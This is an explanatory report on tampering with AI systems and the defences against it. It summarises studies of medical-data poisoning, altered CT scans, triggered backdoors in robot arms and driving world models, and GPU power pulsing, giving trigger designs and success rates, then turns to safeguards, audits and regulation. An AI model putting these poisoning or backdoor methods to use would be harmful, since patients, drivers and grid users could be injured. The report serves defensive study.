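| False medical articles | A model's training text | The model wrote more harmful answers | Whether anyone would act on them |
| Altered CT scans | Scans on their way to a radiologist | Radiologists made wrong diagnoses | Treatment of a real patient |
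| Backdoored robot arm | Recordings used in training | A real arm did the attacker's task | A dangerous task |
| Pulsing GPUs | Only the customer's own programs | Current in a small laboratory grid became distorted | A real data centre or public grid |

### False medical facts in training data

In January 2025, Alber and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* that a tiny amount of false text could make a language model's medical answers more harmful. They used AI to write 150,000 false medical articles in 24 hours and inserted some into the Pile, a public training dataset. In the best-known result, quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) with vaccine misinformation took about 2,000 articles and increased harmful content by 4.8%.

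If that is a relative increase, the poisoned model gave about 105 harmful answers for every 100 that a clean model gave. This effect is much weaker than that of a backdoor that works nearly every time. But the poisoning needs no trigger, so anyone who asks about vaccines might get one of the extra harmful answers.

Common medical benchmarks did not detect the poisoned models, according to NYU Langone, the New York medical centre where the team works. A benchmark asks a fixed set of questions, and few of them are likely to concern the attacker's subject. A model may also pick the right option in a multiple-choice test and still write something false in a longer answer. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* also found that GPT-4o scored about the same on standard medical tests after fine-tuning on poisoned data. An attacker who can edit a model's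 weights can plant false medical facts without poisoning any data, as Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024) did in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*.

People are less likely to act on a false answer if it is absurd. One of the invented articles in Alber and colleagues' study was about the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia, and no surgeon would believe that this is safe. Someone would be much more likely to act on a slightly wrong drug dose.

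The team also built a fact-checker that compares a model's answers with a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drugs treat which diseases. In a simulation, it caught 91.9% of the malicious content. Because it checks only the answers, it works with any model and without access to the training data.

The 91.9% detection rate does not account for false alarms. If an assistant gave 10,000 answers, 100 of them harmful, the checker would catch about 92 of the harmful ones. If it also flagged 5% of the harmless answers, it would raise 495 false alarms, and about five in six flagged answers would be harmless. The checker also depends on its database, which may lack recent findings and which an attacker could also alter.

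### Tumours added to and removed from scans

An attacker can also alter the patient's records without touching the model. In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) tested this in two parts, one on a hospital's network and one with radiologists.

With the hospital's permission, the researchers connected a small computer between a CT scanner and the network that carries its images. Installing it took 30 seconds, and they could then operate it wirelessly from the waiting room. They scanned a medical dummy to check that they could intercept and manipulate the images. One of the hospital's connections was supposed to be encrypted, but the images on it were readable.

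For the second part, they altered lung scans from a public dataset. Their software blanked out a small cube of each scan, and a neural network filled it with tissue that matched the surroundings, with or without a tumour. The matching was important, because when the researchers simply pasted saved tumours into ten other scans, a radiologist identified all ten as fake.

Three radiologists with two to seven years' experience first read 80 scans without knowing that 60 had been altered. The researchers then told them about the attack and gave them 20 more scans, 10 of them altered. The table shows how often the radiologists were wrong about the altered scans.

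| | Tumour added | Tumour removed |
|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 99% | 94% |
| After the warning | 60% | 87% |

The paper also gives slightly higher figures, apparently because they include the results of an AI screening program that did about as badly. The second row is a rough estimate, based on only five scans of each kind. On the unaltered scans in the first test, the radiologists made one wrong diagnosis in 60 readings, so lack of skill does not explain the errors.

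A second opinion on the same scan would probably not have helped, because the radiologists largely agreed with one another, but a different kind of test might have helped. The radiologists thought a third of the added tumours needed immediate surgery or a biopsy. A biopsy would find no cancer, but the patient would have had an unnecessary procedure. A tumour erased from a scan is harder to discover because a patient with a clear scan may get no further tests.

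#### Newer fakes

Mirsky and colleagues had to train their own image generator. That is less necessary now. *MedForge* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) shows that general image editors that follow written instructions can add or remove signs of disease in real scans. *HexMIL* (2026) reports that software for detecting such changes has trouble with images from generators it was not trained on.

RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026) describes a test of 17 radiologists on 264 X-rays, half of them made entirely by AI. When the radiologists did not know the purpose of the study, only seven noticed the fakes, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026). Once they knew some images were fake, they told real from fake about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. More experienced radiologists did no better.

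An accuracy of 75% is far too low for routine screening. If one X-ray in 1,000 were fake and radiologists misjudged a quarter of the real images and a quarter of the fakes, they would suspect about 333 real images for every fake they caught. An attacker who fakes a whole X-ray also has to make it match the patient's earlier ones, and this study did not test whether attackers could do that.

A more reliable defence is for the scanner to sign each image, so that the radiologist's software can detect any later change. The standard file format for medical images can already store a signature, but in 2019 Mirsky and colleagues had not seen any hospital system use this feature. RSNA was still recommending signatures in 2026. A signature does not help if the attacker controls the scanner's computer and alters the image before it is signed.

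### Backdoors in robots and cars

A robot can act on a wrong output before anyone sees it. Many newer robots use a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements. Developers train the model on recordings of someone performing tasks, and an attacker can poison those recordings much as they can poison a coding agent's training data.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *AttackVLA*, tested such a backdoor in simulation and on a real robot arm. In 4% of the recordings, they added an object to the scene and a code word to the instruction, and replaced the correct movements with those for another task. The real arm's normal task was to put a blue cup on a plate. When a blue cube and the code word were present, one backdoored model was supposed to throw a piece of fried chicken in the bin, and another to put it on the plate.

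The real arm did the attacker's task in 50% of tests with the trigger, and completed its normal task in 60% of tests without it. In simulation, the attack's success rate averaged 58.4% across three models. A simpler backdoor that makes the arm open its gripper worked in about 94% of simulated tests on the same model, but in only 20% of tests on the real arm. A backdoor that usually works in simulation may therefore still fail on a physical machine.

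None of the defences that Li and colleagues tried in simulation stopped the attack while keeping the robot usable. Having a language model check instructions for triggers cut the attack's success rate from 75% to 55%, and adding noise to the camera images had no effect. Adding a protective instruction stopped the attack completely, but it also stopped the robot from doing any of its normal tasks.

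Ordinary conditions can also act as the trigger. In *State Backdoor* (2026), the trigger is the arm's starting position, and the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time in tests that included five real-world tasks. In *FlowHijack*, An, Luo and colleagues (2026) used details such as an upside-down cup or an open drawer. One version of their attack shifts the arm's movements slightly so that it misses its target, but keeps its speed close to normal, so an alarm for sudden or violent movement would probably not go off.

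#### Cars

Some driving systems include a world model, which predicts how the scene ahead will change. *BadDreamer* (2026) describes a backdoor that makes this model predict a clear road when the trigger is present, even if there is an obstacle, so the part of the system that steers may not avoid it. The attacker poisons only the video used to train the world model, not the driving instructions, so a developer who checked only the instructions would find nothing wrong.

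*From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) tested a related attack in a simulator where the car reacts to what it perceives. The attacker falsified the data cars share about other vehicles' positions, without using a backdoor. The car braked for no reason on nine of 12 clear roads and lost about half its speed within a second. In another test, it braked late for a stopped vehicle in four of ten cases. In the worst case, it was still travelling at 22 km/h a tenth of a second before the collision, when it was about 60 centimetres away.

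A human supervisor could not react in a tenth of a second, so a car needs another machine to stop a wrong decision from causing harm. Software agents that run commands faster than anyone can read them also need an automated check.

### Disturbing the power grid with rented GPUs

A customer who rents GPUs might be able to destabilise the electricity supply, according to *A cloud tenant could rattle the power grid* (The Next Web, July 2026), which is based on a study by Ji, Pan and Xu, *Bit2Watt* (2026). The attacker would run only permitted programs and alter nobody else's data, models or hardware. This is therefore misuse rather than tampering, but it shows how a computing attack might have physical effects.

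A GPU uses more power when it is busy, so a program that alternates between heavy computation and idling makes the GPU's power use rise and fall. Ji and colleagues produced these swings up to 6,000 times a second. They also hid slower swings inside the training of a language model, where a cloud company would find them harder to recognise.

Two features of modern power supplies could make the swings worse. Solar panels connect to the grid through inverters, whose control systems can amplify certain frequencies. A data centre's power supplies also try to deliver constant power, and power is voltage times current:

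P = V × I

If the voltage supplied to GPUs drops from 225 to 195 volts, they have to draw about 15% more current to get the same power, which can pull the voltage down further. Tests on about 100 real GPUs confirmed that power use stays nearly constant, changing by only about 1% when the voltage changed by that much.

#### The simulated blackout

The alarming results come from simulations. In one, 1,000 GPUs pulsed in a one-megawatt local grid that got 90% of its power from sources such as solar panels. The grid became unstable, meaning that oscillations grew instead of dying away, and harmonic distortion reached 46.8%. Ji and colleagues interpret this as nearly half the current going to waste, and The Next Web repeats the claim. But harmonic distortion normally compares the unwanted frequencies with the main one, and the two do not simply add up. The total current would be:

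√(1 + 0.468²) ≈ 1.10

times the current at the main frequency. The extra current is therefore about 10%, which would still cause overheating.

The simulation also assumed that all 1,000 GPUs pulsed in perfect time, which Ji and colleagues acknowledge is hard to achieve. At 5,000 pulses a second, each cycle lasts 200 microseconds, so timing errors of 100 microseconds would make many of the pulses cancel out. The formula the paper gives for the GPUs' combined power raises another doubt:

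P = 50 + 200 sin(2πft) kilowatts

The power draw given by the formula falls to −150 kilowatts in every cycle, as if the GPUs were feeding electricity back into the grid. The total swing of 400 kilowatts is also about twice the swing the researchers measured on a real GPU of the same type, multiplied by 1,000. Unless the formula is a misprint, the simulation exaggerates the attack.

In a larger simulation of the European transmission network, a disturbance equal to 2% of total demand set off a chain of failures that cut off about 81% of that demand. In a network carrying 300 gigawatts, roughly the EU's average demand, 2% is 6 gigawatts. Drawing that much power would take about 17 million GPUs of the kind used in the study, all running at full power, which is far more than any customer could rent.

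The physical test used six GPUs on a laboratory grid of about eight kilowatts. The GPUs' power supplies absorbed much of the fastest fluctuation, but the backup power unit turned some of it into slower distortion that reached the grid without causing it to collapse.

The study therefore makes local power problems plausible but gives little reason to expect a continental blackout. Large data centres can still affect the grid by accident. In July 2024, a fault in Northern Virginia cut about 1,500 megawatts of demand at once, according to The Next Web, though regulators said there was no crisis.

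### The record of real harm

There seems to be no publicly confirmed case in which deliberate tampering with an AI system's data, weights or hardware injured someone or caused a major wrong decision. The known attacks led to other losses, such as the passwords and data stolen in the LiteLLM and Miasma attacks and the research disrupted by the alleged sabotage at ByteDance. Some chatbots have repeated Russian propaganda, but nobody has traced an important decision to their answers.

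This may be because such attacks are rare. Stolen passwords are easier to turn into money than a wrong diagnosis, and someone who wants to hurt a particular person usually has simpler ways to do it. In many uses, a person still decides whether to act on an AI system's output.

But such cases would be hard to recognise. A tumour missed because of tampering looks like an ordinary mistake, and a hospital that investigates may have no untouched copy of the scan. The allegations at ByteDance suggest that even skilled engineers can overlook sabotage of their own systems. Public databases of AI incidents rely heavily on news reports, so they mostly include cases that somebody has already noticed.

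How much the lack of cases proves depends on the chance, d, that someone would discover a given case, identify the cause and publish it. If there have been k cases, the chance that all of them are still unknown is:

(1 − d)ᵏ

If d is 50%, the chance that five cases would all stay hidden is about 3%. If d is 5%, the chance that 20 cases would all stay hidden is about 36%. The public record is therefore fairly good evidence against frequent attacks that cause spectacular accidents, because investigators examine those accidents closely, but it is weak evidence about attacks on single patients.

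Organisations can help investigators by keeping, for each important decision, the original input, the output, a hash of the model and a record of who acted on the output. Without these, a hospital may be unable to tell whether a wrong diagnosis came from tampering, an ordinary model error or a doctor's mistake.

### Safeguards that break the chain at the end

Safeguards at the last step can work against attacks that earlier procedures missed, because they do not depend on finding out what somebody altered.

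#### A second source of data

A second source helps only if the attacker has not altered it too. If a doctor fails to notice 35% of wrong answers and a separate test misses 20%, about 7% get past both, provided the two fail independently. If the second test uses the same altered scan, it may make the same mistakes, and the share that gets past both could stay close to 35%.

A hospital could confirm an important finding with an ultrasound or a new scan from a machine on another network. A car that receives another vehicle's position could check that position against its own radar. Buying a second AI model is less useful if both models read the same file or started from the same pretrained base.

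#### Fixed limits outside the model

An ordinary program can block certain actions whatever the model outputs. It might cap a robot's speed and force, keep its arm out of areas where people stand, or reject a drug dose above a set maximum. Engineers can test such rules far more thoroughly than a neural network. The rules should run on a separate computer, because an attacker who takes over the machine running the model could otherwise change them.

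Limits prevent extreme actions but do not ensure correct ones. A speed cap would not have stopped the robot from putting the chicken in the bin, and a dose can be within the permitted range but wrong for the patient.

The hospital that sorts its X-rays by urgency could set a maximum waiting time, such as one hour, that applies whatever score the model gives. A backdoor could then delay a patient with a collapsed lung by an hour at most. Batteries in a data centre can similarly smooth out power swings, whichever program causes them.

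#### A safe fallback

When a check fails, the system needs a safe fallback. The X-ray queue can return to order of arrival, and a robot arm can usually stop, although it may need to keep hold of a heavy object. A safe fallback is harder to design for a car, because stopping suddenly on a motorway is dangerous. An attacker may even want to trigger the fallback, as in the false-braking attack, so designers have to consider what would happen if someone triggered it repeatedly. Staff also need practice in working without the AI system.

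#### Human reviewers

Organisations often rely on a person to catch an AI system's mistakes, but people tend to trust automated advice too much, a tendency called automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that this bias can lead people to follow wrong advice and to overlook problems the system did not flag.

*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestions were deliberately wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. For very experienced radiologists, it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

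In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions alone and then with a language model's help, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when a physician had been right and the model was wrong, the physician kept the right answer only 64.6% of the time. Physicians kept it 92% of the time when the model gave no supporting citation and 35% of the time when it did. An attacker who can make a model add convincing references may therefore mislead many more reviewers.

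A third study, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), found that pathology experts abandoned a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. This rate cannot be compared with those in the other studies, because the 560 include assessments where the advice was right. The advice corrected 29 mistakes, fewer than it caused. Time pressure did not make the experts abandon correct judgements more often, but it seemed to make their errors worse.

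None of these studies involved a real attacker, who could choose the cases where a wrong answer would be most believable. The reviewers could also see the original images or questions. When an attacker has altered the image, as in the CT experiment, a reviewer who has only that image is much less able to catch the error.

Asking the AI system to explain itself does not reliably solve the problem. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. The research reviewed in *Trusting the Tool* (2026) found that explanations reduce over-reliance when they make the answer easy to check, but can otherwise increase it. It also found that people rely on the system less when they have to decide before seeing its answer.

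A hospital could therefore have radiologists record their own diagnosis before seeing the model's. When the two differ, the radiologist should have time to look again and permission to order another test. This takes longer than approving the model's answer, so the hospital may want to reserve it for decisions that could seriously harm a patient.

The hospital should also measure how many wrong answers each reviewer catches. It can do this without putting any patient at risk by adding known wrong answers to archived cases. If reviewers catch only 13 of 20, the hospital should not rely on them as its only check.

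## Judging whether the procedures are sufficient

An auditor, regulator or customer may have to decide whether an important AI system is protected well enough against tampering before it goes into use. No procedure keeps out every attacker, so their verdict should say which attackers and what damage it covers. For example, telling a hospital that its X-ray system would withstand a dishonest labeller but not a state that alters its GPUs is much more useful than telling it that the system is secure.

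The reviewer can start from the threat model and write the relevant control beside each point where someone could tamper with the data or hardware. If a point is left blank, nobody has dealt with it. Judging whether the listed controls work is harder.

### Six ways procedures fail

| How the procedure fails | Case | What the reviewer should ask |
|---|---|---|
| The control exists but is off | Two cloud providers left ECC off by default on GPUs they rented out | What is the setting on this machine now? |
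| Attackers have outgrown the control | GPUThor caused a triple bit flip that ECC counted as a successful repair | When did someone last compare this control with new attacks? |
| The maker declared the threat out of scope | Chip makers exclude physical attacks such as TEE.fail | Who deals with the attacks the maker excludes? |
| A stolen credential makes bad files look genuine | Miasma's attackers used a Red Hat employee's account to publish signed malware | What could a thief do with one login? |
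| Several checks rely on one tampered source | Three radiologists largely agreed with one another about altered CT scans | Where does each check get its information? |
| An audit examines documents instead of practice | An anonymous author accused Delve, which certified LiteLLM, of faking compliance | What did the auditor test? |

These failures need different remedies. Staff can turn on ECC in minutes, but they cannot make it repair three flipped bits in one block. If a chip maker does not claim to protect against physical attacks, the customer has to choose a well-guarded data centre, keep the work in its own building, or accept the risk in writing.

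### The allegations against Delve

Delve is a startup that sells software for obtaining security certifications. One of its main products helps companies with SOC 2 reports, in which an outside auditor assesses how a company protects its customers' data. According to Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal*, Delve had raised $32 million at a valuation of $300 million before the allegations.

In *Delve*, an anonymous accuser called DeepDelver published leaked reports and alleged that the company Delve hosted web pages listing security measures its customers had never put in place. Captain Compliance lists further accusations, including that Delve prepared auditors' conclusions in advance and invented evidence of controls. Development Corporate, a website that summarises the allegations, reports that 99.8% of 494 SOC 2 reports contained identical text, including the same grammatical errors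 and nonsensical sentences.

Delve denied generating the reports, according to Development Corporate. Identical text alone would be weak evidence that it did, since auditors often use templates. But even if outside auditors wrote every report, the repeated mistakes would suggest that few people read them carefully.

DeepDelver later published more alleged evidence, including a video and Slack messages, according to TechCrunch's *Delve whistleblower strikes again, with alleged receipts about 'fake compliance'*. Captain Compliance reports that Delve has since left Y Combinator, a startup investor that had backed it. No court or regulator seems to have publicly ruled on whether the accusations are true. Oliver, in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*, found the accusations specific enough to take seriously but had not verified them. Oliver also argues that SOC 2 had already become a box-ticking exercise.

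The attackers got LiteLLM's publishing credentials through a malicious copy of the Trivy scanner. No public evidence shows that a faulty compliance certificate let them in, and a genuine SOC 2 audit could also have missed the weakness. An auditor would have been more likely to find it by asking an engineer to show which credentials the scanner could access.

A reviewer who receives a SOC 2 report should check which type it is and read the auditor's description of each test and its result. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months.

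### Counting layers of protection

Suppose an organisation has four checks, each of which misses 10% of attacks. If they fail independently, the share of attacks that gets past all four is:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000

If three of the checks rely on one source that an attacker has tampered with, they may all fail together. They then give no more protection than a single check:

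0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, or 1 in 100

The organisation still has four checks, but 100 times as many attacks get through as would if the checks were independent. An attacker who can keep trying would have an even chance of succeeding within 69 attempts, rather than about 6,900.

The hospital with the X-ray system could easily make this mistake. Suppose its image archive also holds the approved hashes, the log of changes and the model's test images. Someone with an administrator's password could alter the training images, replace the hashes, delete the log entries and make matching changes to the test images. All three checks would then pass. A radiologist who compared a sample of the training images with the copies still on the scanners might notice the changes, because the attacker would need access to another system to alter those copies.

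Adding a fifth check that also relies on the archive would leave the combined miss rate at 1 in 100. A fifth check with its own source of information and the same 10% miss rate would reduce the combined rate to 1 in 1,000. The reviewer should also confirm that the independent check is running, because without it the combined rate would be 1 in 10.

The 10% is uncertain because organisations usually measure miss rates on known attacks, while a capable attacker looks for one that the checks are likely to miss. Draganov and colleagues' language-model judge, for example, worked well on one kind of poison but missed nearly all the records with hidden traits.

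### What official texts ask for

Four official texts cover much of this subject. *AI Data Security* (2025) is joint guidance from the US National Security Agency (NSA), CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* is a project to adapt NIST's general catalogue of security controls to AI. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) is a European standard from a telecommunications standards body. The European Commission's *Article 15* is the part of the EU AI Act on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

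| Text | Status in December 2026 | Data | Hardware | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA guidance | Advice | Signed record of changes, hashes, screening before training | Secure enclaves, certified storage, secure erasure of drives | Certificates from suppliers, and test results if possible |
| NIST overlays | Unfinished advice | Proposed controls on integrity and provenance | Proposed control on genuine components | Proposed logging, monitoring and attack tests |
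| ETSI standard | Voluntary standard | Record of where public training data came from | No specific requirements for memory or firmware | Audit trail, security tests, tested recovery plan |
| Article 15 | Law, but not yet applicable | Measures against poisoning, where appropriate | Not mentioned separately | Technical documents that demonstrate compliance, under Article 11 |

#### The NSA and CISA guidance

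The agencies published their guidance in May 2025. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) encourages defence companies, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to review the guidance, but does not require them to follow it.

NSA's most useful advice is to keep a signed record of the data's provenance that people can add to but not edit. Whoever revises a dataset signs the new version. Before each training run, staff check the database's certificate, and if the check fails, they stop the run and look for changes. These steps would make it much harder for an insider to alter data unnoticed after it arrives, but they would not reveal data that was poisoned before then.

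Some of the other advice is weaker. Adding clean data to outnumber a few poisoned examples, as NSA suggests, did little against Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning attack and made a hidden backdoor stronger in Clarke and colleagues' experiments. The agencies also treat abrupt changes in a model's performance as a sign of attack and gradual ones as a sign of ordinary data drift, but a backdoor may cause no visible change until someone uses the trigger.

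The guidance suggests trusting text or an image from a web crawl only if it appears on many different websites. This would stop an attacker who controls only one site, but not a propaganda network that posts the same article on hundreds. NSA also advises organisations not to use web-crawled data for now if they cannot vet it properly, which would rule it out for many small developers.

Under the guidance, suppliers should certify that their data and models contain no *known* compromised data. A supplier that has never looked for poisoned data could honestly certify this, so a reviewer should ask what checks the supplier ran.

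The guidance is about data, so its hardware advice is narrow. It does not discuss ECC or the firmware of server controllers, and its advice on disposal covers drives but not the controller's separate memory chip. TEE.fail later broke into secure enclaves, which are protected areas.

#### NIST's unfinished controls

NIST's catalogue, SP 800-53, contains security controls that US federal agencies already have to apply to their systems. An overlay is a selection of these controls adapted to a particular kind of system. NIST says organisations can use as many or as few of its suggestions for AI as they find useful.

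In a discussion draft, NIST (2026) planned to release the first full drafts by the end of June 2026 and to finish the series in 2027 if it had the resources. The discussion draft was still the most recent document on the project's page when NIST last updated the page on 20 October 2026.

The January draft covers only predictive AI, such as a program that forecasts when a machine will break down. NIST plans separate volumes for generative models, agents and AI developers. The draft gives detailed text for 11 controls. One recommends giving each training program its own identity and access to only the datasets it needs, which would reduce what an attacker could do with a stolen credential.

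The controls most relevant to tampering, which cover integrity checks, provenance, genuine components and configuration settings, appear only in a list of further proposals and have no detailed text yet. NIST also chooses controls by matching them to the attacks in its own taxonomy, which leaves attacks on hardware to general cybersecurity. NIST wrote the overlays for organisations that already apply its standard controls for systems of moderate importance, so a reviewer has to check those controls as well.

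#### The ETSI standard

ETSI adopted its standard on 8 December 2025, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish it. The standard is voluntary unless a contract or another rule makes it mandatory. In it, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation.

This distinction matters in a review because developers *shall* document where they got public training data and publish hashes of the model components they release, but only *should* record each page's address and the time they collected it. Without those details, a developer that learns of a poisoned website may be unable to tell whether it trained on the poisoned version. ETSI warns that discovery of poisoned data is "likely to occur after training (if at all)".

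The standard also requires developers and operators to create and test a recovery plan, but it only recommends that operators ensure they can restore a known good state. A reviewer should insist on both, because a recovery plan is little use without a trusted model to restore. The standard also requires organisations to repeat evaluations on released models they intend to use, and recommends using independent security testers.

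ETSI lets operators take the cost of controls into account "in line with their corporate risk tolerance". That is reasonable when the company itself would bear the loss, but if patients or customers would bear it, a reviewer should not judge the controls by the company's risk tolerance alone.

#### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act applies to high-risk systems, which include some AI used in hiring and some AI in medical devices. These systems must resist attempts by unauthorised outsiders to alter how they work. Where appropriate, their makers must also take measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoning of training data and pretrained components. The first requirement doesn't clearly cover insiders, such as a dishonest engineer, but the requirement on poisoning isn't limited to outsiders.

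In July 2026 the EU postponed these duties because standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets the new dates:

- **2 December 2027** for the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment. The original date was 2 August 2026.
- **2 August 2028** for AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices.

A system on the market before the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly. The exemption also covers later units of the same type and model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Industrial robots and other machinery now come under separate machinery rules. The Commission must add matching requirements to those rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.

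Under the regulation, a high-risk system also counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if it falls under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, and meets certain conditions in that law. One condition is that the maker's declaration demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 requires. A reviewer should check whether and how the declaration covers poisoning, since ordinary product security may not address it.

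Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets no maximum attack success rate and prescribes no particular test. The law firm Lewis Silkin points out that the Act gives little guidance on which measures are "appropriate". Makers must prepare technical documents that demonstrate compliance, so an inspector who reads only those could repeat the mistake of auditing documents instead of practice.

### Tests a reviewer can demand

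None of these texts specifically calls for an organisation to plant false records in its own data or to prove that ECC is on. A reviewer can request both of these tests and three others.

1. **Plant harmless test records.** Send false but harmless records through a supplier's normal route and count how many the staff and software catch.
2. **Run a restore drill.** Have staff restore an earlier approved model on an isolated machine, check its hash and test it.
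3. **Read the settings on live machines.** Choose the machines at random and watch while someone reads the state of ECC, the IOMMU and the firmware.
4. **Try to release a change with one account.** The system should refuse to publish a harmless test model until a second person approves it.
5. **Trace one recent answer.** Ask for the input, the model's hash, the version of the training data and the names of the data's suppliers.

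The planted records should include some that look plausible, because catching obvious nonsense proves little. The reviewer keeps a list of their hashes, and the team stops the test before training so that any missed records cannot affect a model. Twenty records are enough to reveal a poor procedure, but not to prove that a procedure is excellent. If the true miss rate were 14%, the chance of catching all 20 would still be:

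0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05

The restore drill should begin with a date that the reviewer chooses, such as the day a supplier first delivered data. Some organisations will find that all their saved models are newer than that date. The drill also gives a realistic recovery time. If a hospital's plan allows two hours and the drill takes nine, the radiologists need to be ready to work without the model for a full shift.

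Screenshots are poor evidence of live settings because they may be old or come from another machine. Software can collect the settings from every machine, and the reviewer can then check a few directly. Both steps should be repeated after updates and repairs, which can restore default settings.

These tests cannot show whether the organisation has left a threat out of scope. To find out, the reviewer has to read the suppliers' security documents, list the attacks they exclude and ask who is responsible for defending against each one.

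### Who may withdraw a model

A response plan should name the people who can take a model out of use, with a deputy for nights and holidays. Otherwise staff may spend hours looking for someone with the authority to decide while the model keeps giving answers. The hospital's plan might look like this.

| Decision | Who takes it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Stop using the model and return to order of arrival | The radiologist on duty or the IT manager on call, acting alone | Within 15 minutes of a serious alarm |
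| Save the weights, inputs and logs | The engineer on call | Before anyone restarts or repairs the machine |
| Look for affected patients | The patient-safety officer | The same day |
| Put a model back into use | The heads of radiology and IT, acting together | After tests on an isolated machine |

One person can stop the model because a short interruption does little harm here, while a delay in stopping it could hurt a patient. Two people have to approve the model before it returns to use, so that one dishonest or hurried employee cannot reinstate a tampered version. The plan should also assume that the hospital will replace the model, since no known method of removing a backdoor is fully reliable.

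The person who can stop the model should not need permission from anyone whose budget or bonus depends on keeping it running. Staff need to know that they will not be punished for a reasonable false alarm. But an attacker might cause false alarms to keep the model out of use, so the plan should require someone to investigate if the model is repeatedly withdrawn.

### When the controls cost too much

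Companies can reasonably object that, for a low-stakes system, such controls cost more than the risk warrants. Suppose an app suggests tags for holiday photos, and the worst tampering would cost its maker $20,000 a year in complaints and repairs. A full programme of relabelling, model scans, guarded hardware and outside audits might cost $150,000. Even if an attack were certain every year, the programme would cost more than seven times the damage it prevented.

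For the hospital, the same programme could be worthwhile. If tampering could do $5 million of damage and the controls would prevent half of it, the programme pays for itself once the yearly chance of such an attack exceeds:

150,000 / (0.5 × 5,000,000) = 6%

The hospital may not know whether the chance is above or below 6%. It could start with the cheaper controls, such as a second labelling firm and a maximum waiting time. It should count harm to patients as well as its own costs.

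The official texts allow this kind of judgement. ETSI mentions cost explicitly, and Article 15 requires measures appropriate to the circumstances and the risks.

The objection is weaker when a low-stakes model runs on an important computer. The malicious LiteLLM packages stole passwords and cloud keys regardless of what the victim's AI system was for. If the photo app's server holds keys whose theft could cost the company $2 million, spending $5,000 a year on basic precautions is worthwhile as long as it lowers the yearly chance of that loss by at least 0.25 percentage points. These precautions would include fixed software versions, model files that cannot run code, few permissions and a saved copy of the last good model.

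A company should also repeat the assessment when it gives the system new permissions, lets it act without a person's approval or uses its output to train another model. The photo app's tags would need much more protection, for example, if another team began using them to train a face-recognition system for the police.
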